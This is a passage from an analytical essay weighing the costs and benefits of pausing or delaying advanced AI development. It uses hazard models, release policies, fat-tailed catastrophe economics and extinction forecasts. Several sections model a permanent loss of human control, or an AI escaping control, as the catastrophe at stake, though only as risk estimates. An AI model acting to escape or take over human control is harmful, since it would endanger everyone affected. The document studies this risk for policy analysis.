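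Häggström also accuses Bostrom of in effect arguing for haste while leaving himself room to disown the argument, and fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally. The paper states its assumptions and ends by disclaiming any policy prescription. But its conclusion presents surgery as the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence, without repeating that this holds only if the interests of existing people are all that matters.

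Even a modest concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. One commenter recalculated the basic model for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait for purely self-interested people is eight months, and they can expect to live another 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years and still expect to live another 1,008. The longer wait would reduce the risk of extinction from about 19 percent to about 6 percent.

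## How much does a delay change the risk of catastrophe?

The net risk change, Δp, is the least certain number in the break-even condition. Governments record deaths, and researchers can ask people what a chatbot is worth to them, but nobody can observe how likely a catastrophe was or how likely it would have been a year later. Estimates of Δp therefore come from models, and they depend mostly on how fast the modeller thinks research will make AI safer. In Gan's model, introduced earlier, a one-year pause could cut a 75 percent risk to 17 percent or raise it slightly.

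### Danger from time and danger from progress

State hazard grows with time, and step hazard grows with each advance to a stronger model. Suppose a company's current model has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and moving to the next model adds a one-off risk of 5 percent. If the move takes six months, the total risk is about 6.1 percent. If the company spreads the same work over a year, the total rises to 7.3 percent, because the current model is in use for longer and the move is no safer. The slower schedule is safer only if researchers use the extra six months to reduce the risk of the move from 5 percent to below about 3.9 percent.

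A complete stop removes step hazard only until development resumes. State hazard continues during the stop, both from AI systems that already exist and from dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, which a more capable AI might have helped to prevent.

Damon Binder's 2021 timing model, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote, turns this into a rule for when to stop waiting. Let h be the chance per year that something else destroys humanity before superintelligence arrives, P the chance that launching it now would do so, and r the rate at which safety research lowers P. Waiting a little longer gives the other dangers more time to destroy a future that had a 1 − P chance of going well, which costs h × (1 − P) per year. It also makes the launch safer by r × P per year. Waiting stops paying when the two are equal, which happens at

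P = h / (h + r)

This resembles Bostrom's threshold for people alive today, but uses the hazard of extinction instead of the ordinary death rate. If h is 0.1 percent a year and research removes 10 percent of the remaining launch risk each year, the best time to launch is when P has fallen to about 0.9 percent. Starting from 20 percent, reaching that level takes 29 years, compared with a delay of eight months in Bostrom's basic model. A government that feared for its own survival might use an h of 1 percent a year, and would then launch at a risk of almost 9 percent.

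If research has stopped making the launch safer, r is zero and waiting only adds danger, however high P is. Under any constant h, humanity is eventually destroyed, so waiting forever is never the best choice in the model. The model includes only survival, so a planner who also cared about the benefits lost by waiting would launch sooner.

### What a year of safety research might achieve

Gan models a period that begins with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, it lasts 18 months. A company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, and its hazard at any moment is

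[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best model, h(F) is the state hazard of having that model in the world, and k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards, for the current model and every later one.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent for the probability of catastrophe if AI development goes at full speed. Three-quarters of that risk falls in the last three months, when AI is improving fastest and each model is more dangerous than the one before.

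Gan's safest policy is to learn first, with the year of pure safety research described earlier followed by development on the original schedule. By the end of that year, the company's computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This lowers the risk to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, and to 8 percent if it is 0.69 times as productive. In the second case, the risk from going ahead at full speed would be about 88 percent by Gan's formulas, higher than the 75 percent benchmark.

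The model's central assumption is that a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan derived this rate, rather than measuring it, from the AI Futures Project's judgment that outside risk assessment could lower the 75 percent to about 40. Gan treated outside risk assessment as a one-year pause and calculated how productive research would have to be for the pause to have that effect. Because the 8.3 percent figure was calculated by assuming that a pause reduces risk, the model cannot serve as evidence that delay works.

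In the calculation behind the 8.3 percent, a 75 percent probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. A year of research at this rate reduces that to 0.493. Waiting adds only 0.018, since the first model isn't very dangerous. The new total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent probability.

The table repeats this calculation for other rates of progress. Like the original, it assumes that computing power does not grow during the pause. The last column starts from a 5 percent risk, which is close to what AI researchers estimate in surveys.

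| Productivity of safety research | Risk after a one-year pause, starting from 75% | Net risk change | Net risk change, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice Gan's central value | 17% | 58 points | 4.3 points |
| Gan's central value | 40% | 35 points | 3.1 points |
| A half | 57% | 18 points | 1.9 points |
| A quarter | 67% | 8 points | 1.0 point |
| A tenth | 72% | 3 points | 0.4 points |
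| Zero | 75.7% | −0.7 points | −0.1 points |

In the earlier worked example, a one-year delay had to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.76 percentage points to break even if AI would prevent every death, and by 0.076 points if it would prevent a tenth of them. Someone who puts the initial risk at 75 percent should favour the pause even if safety research is only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes. With the same pessimism about research but an initial risk of 5 percent, the pause cuts the risk by 0.4 points, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many deaths AI would prevent. If research achieves nothing, the pause isn't worth it at either initial risk.

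A regulator has to write rules without knowing which row is right. Gan considers a regulator who promises that the hazard across three companies will never exceed 0.049 a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late. Without protection, the final model would have about 57 times the permitted hazard, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety and research is as productive as in Gan's central case, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as that, no schedule can meet both limits. The learn-first policy meets them if research is at least 0.69 times as productive. Whether any schedule can meet both between 0.57 and 0.69 is unresolved.

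Even if companies obeyed the ceiling, the probability of catastrophe would reach 77 percent with the hazard at the permitted maximum for all 30 months. The learn-first policy is much safer because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time.

### Pausing early or late

In Gan's main scenario, a month of delay lowers the final probability of catastrophe most at the beginning, by about three percentage points. The reduction shrinks over time because the current model becomes more dangerous to keep in the world and less hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent. After month 15.9 of the 18, another month of delay with the usual level of safety research increases the risk. If the company spends the pause serving customers and does no dedicated safety research, further delay increases the risk after month 14.8.

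This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to build the system quickly and pause late. The conclusions differ because Bostrom expects researchers to learn much faster once they can study the finished system, whereas Gan's main scenario holds the rate constant. When Gan lets research become three times as productive by the end of the period, an immediate pause is still best. If half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless by the end, the best time to start a one-year pause moves to month 9.2. Even then, starting immediately leaves a risk of 30 percent, compared with 27 percent at the best time, while starting too late can raise the risk much more.

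If safety research achieves nothing in the extra time, most of the rules Gan tests make catastrophe more likely than going at full speed. One rule limits the share of computing power that goes to capability research, which extends the 18 months to 30 and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another forces companies to do their research with models that are 21 months old, which slows development most towards the end, when the hazard is highest. This raises the probability by 16.8 points.

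Gan also compares the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Pauses that move computing power into safety early lower the probability by 21 to 68 points in all ten. The effect of a hazard ceiling ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, because a ceiling slows development mainly near the end. The comparison supports early safety work more strongly than delay in general. But in every version, Gan assumes that companies follow the rules and that regulators can tell safety research from capability research, a distinction the AI Futures Project considers hard to make.

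### Restrictions that leak

Withholding a finished model changes the risk differently, because some people can get a substitute. Under the assumptions described earlier, well-resourced attackers get one sooner than ordinary defenders do. But casual attackers can't steal a model or train their own, so a restriction may keep the capability from them almost entirely, and releasing the model gives them nearly all of it at once.

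Commey compares four policies for a model that already exists: keeping it permanently on the company's servers, giving chosen defenders a head start before publishing it, publishing it immediately with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions. Each policy's score is its benefits minus the harm from attackers and a one-time tail-risk penalty for losses that nobody can reverse once copies are public. A head start also lowers the score by 0.10 units for each year it lasts. With Commey's illustrative numbers, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years, which scores −1.07. Immediate publication with safeguards scores −1.11, keeping the model on the company's servers −1.46, and publication with minimal restrictions −1.96.

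The tail cost, which matters most for a catastrophe, is an input to the model. Commey sets it at 0.38 for publication with safeguards. In the model, waiting 1.72 years only postpones this loss, without making publication any safer. A discount rate of 35 percent a year then shrinks the loss to 0.21, and this reduction of 0.17 almost exactly offsets the loss from waiting. At a rate of 3 percent, the reduction would be about 0.02, so this part of the case for a head start would nearly vanish.

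The ranking also changes with the other inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publication with safeguards is best in 43.6 percent, a head start in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted publication in 6.8 percent. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. Widening the input ranges raises permanent control's share to 32.3 percent.

A head start reduces risk only if defenders finish their preparations before attackers find a substitute. With Commey's main numbers, the chance of that is about 72 percent. If attackers need three months on average and defenders need two years, a one-year head start works only 11 percent of the time, and a longer one would hardly help.

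The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think leaks like these are a reason to rely on resilience instead. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that limits on who may have capable models become harder to enforce as costs fall, and that concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure. They would rather make society harder to harm no matter who has the technology, for example by helping defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

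One reply is that even a leaky restriction can provide time to build defences. This is the "adaptation buffer" that Toner considers achievable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar reason for slowing frontier AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He said society may need time to "harden" against each new level of capability. Another reason to keep some restrictions is that they stop many casual attackers, who are numerous.

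Resilience also works less well against the danger that Gan models. Better software and faster vaccines limit what criminals can do with AI, but they may not stop a system more capable than all the defenders. Also, nobody can obtain a substitute for a model that no company has built. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, which would leave time for defences to develop alongside it. If companies instead pass through Gan's whole period in 18 months, resilience and delay are complements, because the defences would not be ready without the delay.

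### What the announced delays achieve

Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a pause's effect can differ greatly from what its length suggests. The company moved the start of pretraining, the longest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its goals match what its developers intend). He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

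Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. His group, the AI Futures Project, thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small because the delay applies only to the training run, while the company's other research continues.

Between 340,000 and 510,000 people die worldwide in two to three days. Even if AI would have prevented all of these deaths, a delay of that length would break even by lowering the risk of extinction by between one chance in 24,000 and one in 16,000. A three-day delay at the start of Gan's scenario would lower the risk by about 0.3 percentage points, or one chance in 350. This comparison strongly favours the delay, but only for someone who accepts the 75 percent risk and the assumed productivity of research.

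How Anthropic uses the time may matter more than the few days of delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related work. In Gan's terms, this adds to S and slows F. If their work is useful, the move would reduce risk even if the next model arrived on time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that he wants slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable, and wants all the companies to spend the extra time on "serious preventative controls". Outsiders can't easily check how a company uses the time. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway.

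A rule that slows research itself has a larger effect. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research. These waits add up because each model helps to build the next. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that to delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five, with wide uncertainty.

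Others consider these measures far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the driver should stop. He had taken Amodei's original proposal to mean slowing to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, that is a ten-year delay. In the earlier worked example, a delay of that length needs to reduce the risk by 7.6 points if AI would prevent every death. A six-week pause provides almost no evidence about whether a ten-year delay would achieve that.

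### Rivals and stockpiled computing power

A pause by one company or country may give the lead to a more reckless rival. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suggests how a company might see the choice. Suppose it expects a 20 percent chance of disaster if it builds advanced AI first and 40 percent if somebody else does. If a pause would lower its own risk to 15 percent, but has a probability q of costing it the lead, the net risk change in percentage points is

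5 − 25 × q

The pause makes the world safer only if q is below one in five. Every company can reason this way, including the one the others consider reckless, so they may all keep going even when they would all prefer to slow down together.

The size of the lead limits how long a country can safely wait by itself. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and therefore requires an agreement with China. He would stop AI research as soon as possible while negotiating one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The disagreement between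 Lifland and Amodei is largely about how fast safety research can progress. If a year or two of safety research is enough, one country's lead might be long enough to allow it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research, while leaving current applications in use. It relies heavily on verification because the parties don't trust each other. Such an agreement would greatly reduce q, but Bostrom warns that some parties might cheat in secret, and that accusations of cheating could start a conflict.

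Computing power also builds up during a pause, growing sixteenfold in two years at Gan's rate. Progress is then faster when the pause ends, which may leave people less time to notice problems. Bostrom adds that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. A pause might even last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, and then no government could control them.

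In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, assuming computing power keeps growing. The pause adds 0.028 to the total hazard, but the company then spends less time at each dangerous level of capability, which removes 0.201. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the probability of catastrophe, because the AI the company already has is by then too dangerous.

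This benefit depends on each step being equally dangerous however fast a company takes it. If haste makes each step more dangerous, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider possible, the benefit could disappear or turn into a loss. The assumption looks doubtful for a company that has just ended a pause and wants to make up for lost time. Rules that release computing power gradually would reduce this danger.

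### Enforcement, other dangers and permanent bans

A long pause needs some authority to enforce it, and Bostrom fears that the necessary surveillance could push the world towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security might also move the work into military programmes, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. A lasting tyranny could be comparably bad to a catastrophe, though the break-even condition doesn't count it as one because humans would still control the future. This risk depends on what a government has to monitor. Watching a few very large data centres is much less intrusive than inspecting everyone's computer, which is another reason a short pause is safer than one that lasts until ordinary hardware is powerful enough to develop advanced AI.

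Bostrom suggests that a pause could also fail politically if it came too early, because people might decide that it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. This risk weighs against the advantage of early pauses in Gan's model, which leaves out public reaction.

The exposure to other dangers is easier to estimate roughly. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war, or about 0.03 percent a year combined. If advanced AI would have removed all of that danger, a year's delay adds about 0.03 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. This is small beside most of the figures in the table above, but each further year of delay adds it again, while the benefit of further safety research probably shrinks. The yearly risk could also grow if existing AI systems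 make weapons easier to build, since pausing frontier development would leave those systems in use.

The largest possible loss from a temporary pause, as Bostrom warns, would come from it becoming permanent. In the worked example where AI would prevent every death, all 8.2 billion people now alive would eventually die under a permanent ban, as many as extinction would kill. A 1 percent chance that a one-year pause becomes permanent therefore adds 82 million expected deaths, more than the 62 million from the year itself. The break-even risk reduction rises from 0.76 to about 1.76 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, it rises from 0.076 to about 0.18.

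Few advocates of delay want a permanent ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, as Bostrom acknowledges. But the people who start a pause may not decide when it ends, and a government that ends it takes the blame if something then goes wrong.

The worry that a pause could become permanent also conflicts with some of the other objections. If chips keep improving, rivals keep working in secret and people find ways around the restrictions within a couple of years, a ban is unlikely to last forever. A critic can reasonably worry that a pause will be too weak or that it will be too strong, but should not count the full harms of both against the same pause.

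## Which assumptions about extreme outcomes reverse the result?

The break-even condition has so far compared the forgone gain with a catastrophe of known size. But an AI accident could kill a million people, a billion or everyone, so the average loss depends on how quickly the probability of an accident falls as the death toll rises. Nobody can infer that rate from past experience, and a modest change in it is enough to make an otherwise bad delay worthwhile.

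### An accident of unknown size

Suppose an AI accident would kill at least 1 million people, and the chance that it kills more than x people is

(1 million / x)^α

A smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 2, one accident in 100 kills more than 10 million people. If α is 1, one in ten does, and if α is 0.5, nearly one in three. The death toll can't exceed the world's population of 8.2 billion, or 8,200 million, so any accident that the formula would make larger simply kills everyone. The expected number of deaths, in millions, is

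1 + (8,200^(1 − α) − 1) / (1 − α)

or 1 + ln 8,200 when α is exactly 1.

Suppose a one-year delay lowers the probability of such an accident by 10 percentage points but leads to 6.2 million deaths that AI would have prevented, as in the earlier example where AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths. The delay then prevents as many expected deaths as it causes if the average accident kills 62 million people, which happens when α is about 0.66.

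| α | Chance that an accident kills everyone | Expected deaths in an accident | Lives the delay saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 67 million | 2 million | 0.2 million |
| 1 | 1 in 8,200 | 10 million | 1 million |
| 0.66 | 1 in 380 | 62 million | 6.2 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 91 | 180 million | 18 million |

When α is 1, accidents ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of death tolls adds the same 2.3 million deaths to the average. When α is 0.5, the largest accidents contribute the most, and half of the expected deaths come from the 1.1 percent of accidents that kill everyone.

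Even a record of real accidents would leave α uncertain. If ten accidents gave an estimate of 0.66, the standard error would be about 0.21. The expected toll would be about 260 million deaths if α were one standard error lower, and about 18 million if it were one standard error higher. There are no AI accidents on this scale to learn from.

A smooth curve may also be the wrong shape, because an AI that escaped human control might either fail early or kill everyone, with little in between. If α is 1 but there is also a separate chance that an accident kills everyone, the delay becomes worthwhile once that chance exceeds about one in 160.

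Counting future people gives the far end of the tail more weight. If they count for 1,000 times as much as the present population, as in the earlier example, and only extinction prevents their lives, then with α at 1 the average loss rises from 10 million lives to about 1 billion. The delay then saves 101 million lives instead of 1 million and is clearly worthwhile. It would still come out slightly ahead if future people also lost a full year of value, which the earlier calculation put at 82 million lives. With α at 2, extinction is so rare that the average loss rises only from 2 million to 2.1 million, and the delay is still not worthwhile. The break-even α rises from 0.66 to about 1.32.

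### Why learning from few data fattens the tail

Climate economists argued about a similar problem around 2010. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the "dismal theorem". It shows that when people have only limited data about how variable the future is, their expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite.

Weitzman asks how much people today would give up for one extra unit of consumption that is certain to arrive in the future. The unit is worth more if they turn out to be poor. If future consumption is c times today's, its value is proportional to c^(−γ), so with γ at 2, halving consumption makes the extra unit four times as valuable. Suppose the logarithm of c follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The average value of the extra unit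 is then proportional to

e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2)

This grows quickly with s but is always finite.

In practice, nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, which can't rule out a value much larger than the estimate. They must therefore average over many bell curves, some of them very wide. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost normal in the middle but has a fat tail, because its probabilities fall only as a power of the distance from the centre. More observations raise that power and thin the tail, but no finite number makes it as thin as the normal distribution's.

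The loss then grows faster than the probability shrinks. Suppose the probability density falls with the tenth power of the distance. An outcome with a logarithm of −20 is about 1,000 times less likely than one with a logarithm of −10, but with γ at 2, the extra unit of consumption is about 485 million times as valuable there. The gap keeps widening further out, so the average is infinite.

But a logarithm of −10 means living on 1/22,000 of today's consumption, and people would starve long before that. Weitzman therefore adds a level of consumption at which people die, and ties it to the value of a statistical life. Let λ be the value of a life as a multiple of a person's consumption. With γ at 2, people die when consumption falls to 1/(1 + λ) of today's level. To remove a probability p of everyone's death, it is worth giving up a share of consumption equal to

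pλ / (1 + pλ)

Weitzman puts λ at roughly 100 for an individual life, and thinks that the survival of civilisation could justify a much higher figure, such as 1,000. Removing a 0.5 percent risk is worth 33 percent of consumption if λ is 100 and 83 percent if it is 1,000. The cap makes the answer finite, but the answer now depends on λ, which Weitzman thinks economists can know only to within a factor of ten.

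### Nordhaus's critique and Weitzman's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus objected that the theorem requires a very fat tail and utility that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. He considers the second assumption unrealistic. Under that assumption, society would have to spend a large fraction of world income to deflect an asteroid with even a one in 10^1,000,000 chance of reducing consumption to zero.

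Nordhaus also looked for evidence of how fat the tail is, using large falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent, which plays the same role as α, is about 4.2 for all the disasters and about 2.4 for the most severe. For an exponent of 3, he calculates that the theorem would apply only if γ were at least 4. His exponents describe cumulative probabilities, for which the threshold is actually 3, but that is still above the value of 2 in Jones's main examples. The data are useful evidence about ordinary economic collapses but much weaker evidence about a disaster that reaches every country at once, because all of these countries survived, usually with a working world economy around them.

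A more important objection for delay is that the theorem contains no policy, so it describes how bad the future might be without showing that anyone can improve it. Nordhaus points out that if no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should have no effect on the choice of policy. The same is true of AI accidents. Suppose that α is 0.5 and that the delay's 10-point reduction in risk comes entirely from accidents that kill fewer than 100 million people, while larger ones remain as likely as before. The average accident it prevents would then kill 10 million people instead of 180 million. The delay would save 1 million lives, which is no longer enough to outweigh the benefits lost by waiting.

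Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered an earlier version of these objections. He agreed that economists can easily remove the infinity by changing the utility function or cutting off the tail. But the result depends on exactly where they make the cut, and they have no good way to choose where. He compared the problem to the Cuban missile crisis, when people were right to worry about an unlikely nuclear war even though nobody could have calculated its probability.

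In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) called the infinity a "side show" and gave a clearer example of the underlying problem. He fitted a fat-tailed and a normal distribution to the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C, so evidence about moderate warming would hardly distinguish them. But the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4 percent under the fat-tailed distribution and less than one in a million under the normal one.

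Weitzman also argued that someone who finds a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model equally credible should lean towards the conclusions of the fat-tailed one, because the consequences are so unequal. The accident example supports this. If α is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the expected number of deaths is 91 million and the delay is worthwhile. Using the average α of 1.25 would give only 4.6 million, and the delay would not be worthwhile. A one-in-three chance that α is 0.5 is just about enough to justify the delay.

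### Which objections survive

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the criticisms into three groups and finds that only those aimed at the utility function hold up. He rejects some critics' argument that the theorem is irrelevant to policy because it shows only that people would pay any price for the first tiny, certain improvement in the future, while the best total amount to spend is still finite. Millner replies that no climate policy offers a certain improvement, and that if spending leaves even a small chance of disaster, the theorem can apply to the choice of policy too. In one version with standard climate assumptions, the expected loss is infinite for any γ above 1.5 unless policy makes the tail thinner.

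Other critics doubted that the tail is fat. Millner accepts that Weitzman's statistical argument is fragile, since another equally respectable way of representing ignorance about s gives a thin tail. He also accepts that physics may limit how much the planet can warm by any given date. But extreme warming could still reduce consumption to zero, and with a γ of 1 or more, any positive chance of that makes the expected loss infinite.

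The objection to the utility function succeeds because economists can choose a function with a lower bound. In the standard function, a γ above 1 limits how good well-being can get but not how bad poverty can be. If the function is bounded both above and below, the expected loss is finite, and small enough probabilities of extreme outcomes cannot change which policy is best.

Millner warns that choosing the floor is an ethical problem. Even if every individual's utility has a floor, the sum of their utilities can lack one if a few people are extremely averse to risk. Weitzman's framework also leaves out changes in population, which Millner considers absurd in a model where consumption falls to zero. This omission is especially serious for AI, because most of what is at stake is the number of people who die or never live.

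### What carries over to extinction

The break-even condition can't produce an infinity as long as L is finite. Jones likewise gives death a utility of zero instead of minus infinity. The strict form of the dismal theorem therefore doesn't apply to AI extinction in these models, so it can't show that every delay is worthwhile.

The result is still sensitive to the tail. Nordhaus suggests testing for this by including rarer and rarer events and checking whether the best policy stops changing. In the accident example it always does, because no accident can kill more than 8.2 billion people. But with α at 0.5, someone who ignored the roughly 3 percent of accidents that kill more than 1 billion people would calculate an average toll of about 31 million and wrongly reject the delay.

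Millner's reassurance about small probabilities is also limited, because how small a probability must be before it can be ignored depends on the size of the loss. The earlier break-even figures are thresholds of this kind. If counting future people makes the loss 1,000 times larger, these thresholds fall by a factor of about 1,000.

In 2009, Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible global catastrophes, but he found climate change more worrying than the rest. He compared them by asking how much people know that would justify a low probability for extreme outcomes. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to say with some confidence that a large impact is very unlikely. By that standard, advanced AI now looks like a strong candidate for a fat tail, because it has no comparable record.

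Fat tails don't automatically favour delay. Weitzman notes that proposed solutions can have fat tails of their own, such as the risk of carbon dioxide escaping from underground storage. The rare bad outcomes of delaying AI include a permanent ban and a lasting tyranny, and a fair comparison has to include them on the same terms as an AI catastrophe.

### Forecasts of extinction

The probability of catastrophe is as hard to estimate as its size. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports a median of 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters.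 The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Participants had money at stake and tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The forecasts predate almost every AI system now in use, so the same people may give different answers today.

A delay can at most remove the whole risk. The table shows what share of each forecast risk a one-year delay would have to remove to break even, using the earlier thresholds of 0.076 and 0.76 percentage points and counting only people alive today. It includes the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, although that figure is for AI takeover rather than extinction.

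| Forecast | Risk | Share to remove if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | Share to remove if AI would prevent all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | 30% | impossible |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 20% | impossible |
| Superforecasters, upper quartile | 1% | 8% | 76% |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 2.5% | 25% |
| AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | 0.6% | 6% |
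| AI Futures Project | 75% | 0.1% | 1% |

If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths and a year of safety research would remove a third of the risk, every forecast in the table supports a one-year delay. If AI would prevent every death, the typical superforecaster should oppose that delay even if it were certain to make AI safe.

The way people combine uncertain estimates also changes the answer. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent. The essay was written for a contest whose organisers considered 7 to 35 percent a reasonable range. Bates argues that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and that the true risk is probably below 3 percent. In the comments on *dissolving ai risk*, readers argued over whether to combine forecasts with a simple average or a geometric one, which gives high estimates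 less weight. For risks of 0.1 and 30 percent, the simple average is about 15 percent and the geometric average is 1.7 percent.

If a person considers both risk estimates equally likely to be correct, the simple average is the right one for a decision based on expected value. A delay that halved the risk would lower it by 15 percentage points in one case and by almost nothing in the other, or by about 7.5 points on average. The chance that the risk is high therefore still matters, even if the risk is probably low. Geometric averages are easier to defend for combining the opinions of different forecasters, some of whom may be overconfident.

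### Are the forecasts good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, but human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low figure, which would describe today's technology instead of the future systems people fear. A forecaster can also reason from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but nobody has such a theory of AI progress and human control. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesswork.

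Skill at forecasting ordinary events is little evidence of skill at forecasting rare ones, so a good track record doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives an answer below 1 percent. It would take about 100 million forecasts under a common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another rule, to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would score higher. This is a serious difficulty for decisions about delay, because both break-even figures lie in the range where such errors are almost impossible to detect.

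They also see reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. One widely used scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose the high end of their range.

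Defenders of forecasting reply that vague words are no more reliable than numbers. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people see who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement scenario planning. This is a good reason to forecast developments over the next few years, but it doesn't show that the people who forecast those accurately will also be right about extinction.

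A stronger reply is that a government can't avoid making a judgement by ignoring the forecasts. If it goes ahead because it distrusts every estimate, it acts as if Δp were below the break-even figure, and its evidence for that is no better than the evidence for the forecasts. It also doesn't need a precise forecast, because it only has to judge whether Δp is above or below that figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the political principle that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. Weitzman puts the burden on anyone who leaves the tail out of a cost-benefit analysis. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing when a government may use force, while Weitzman is discussing what an analyst should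 calculate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions, so their argument is much weaker against a voluntary delay than against a legal ban.

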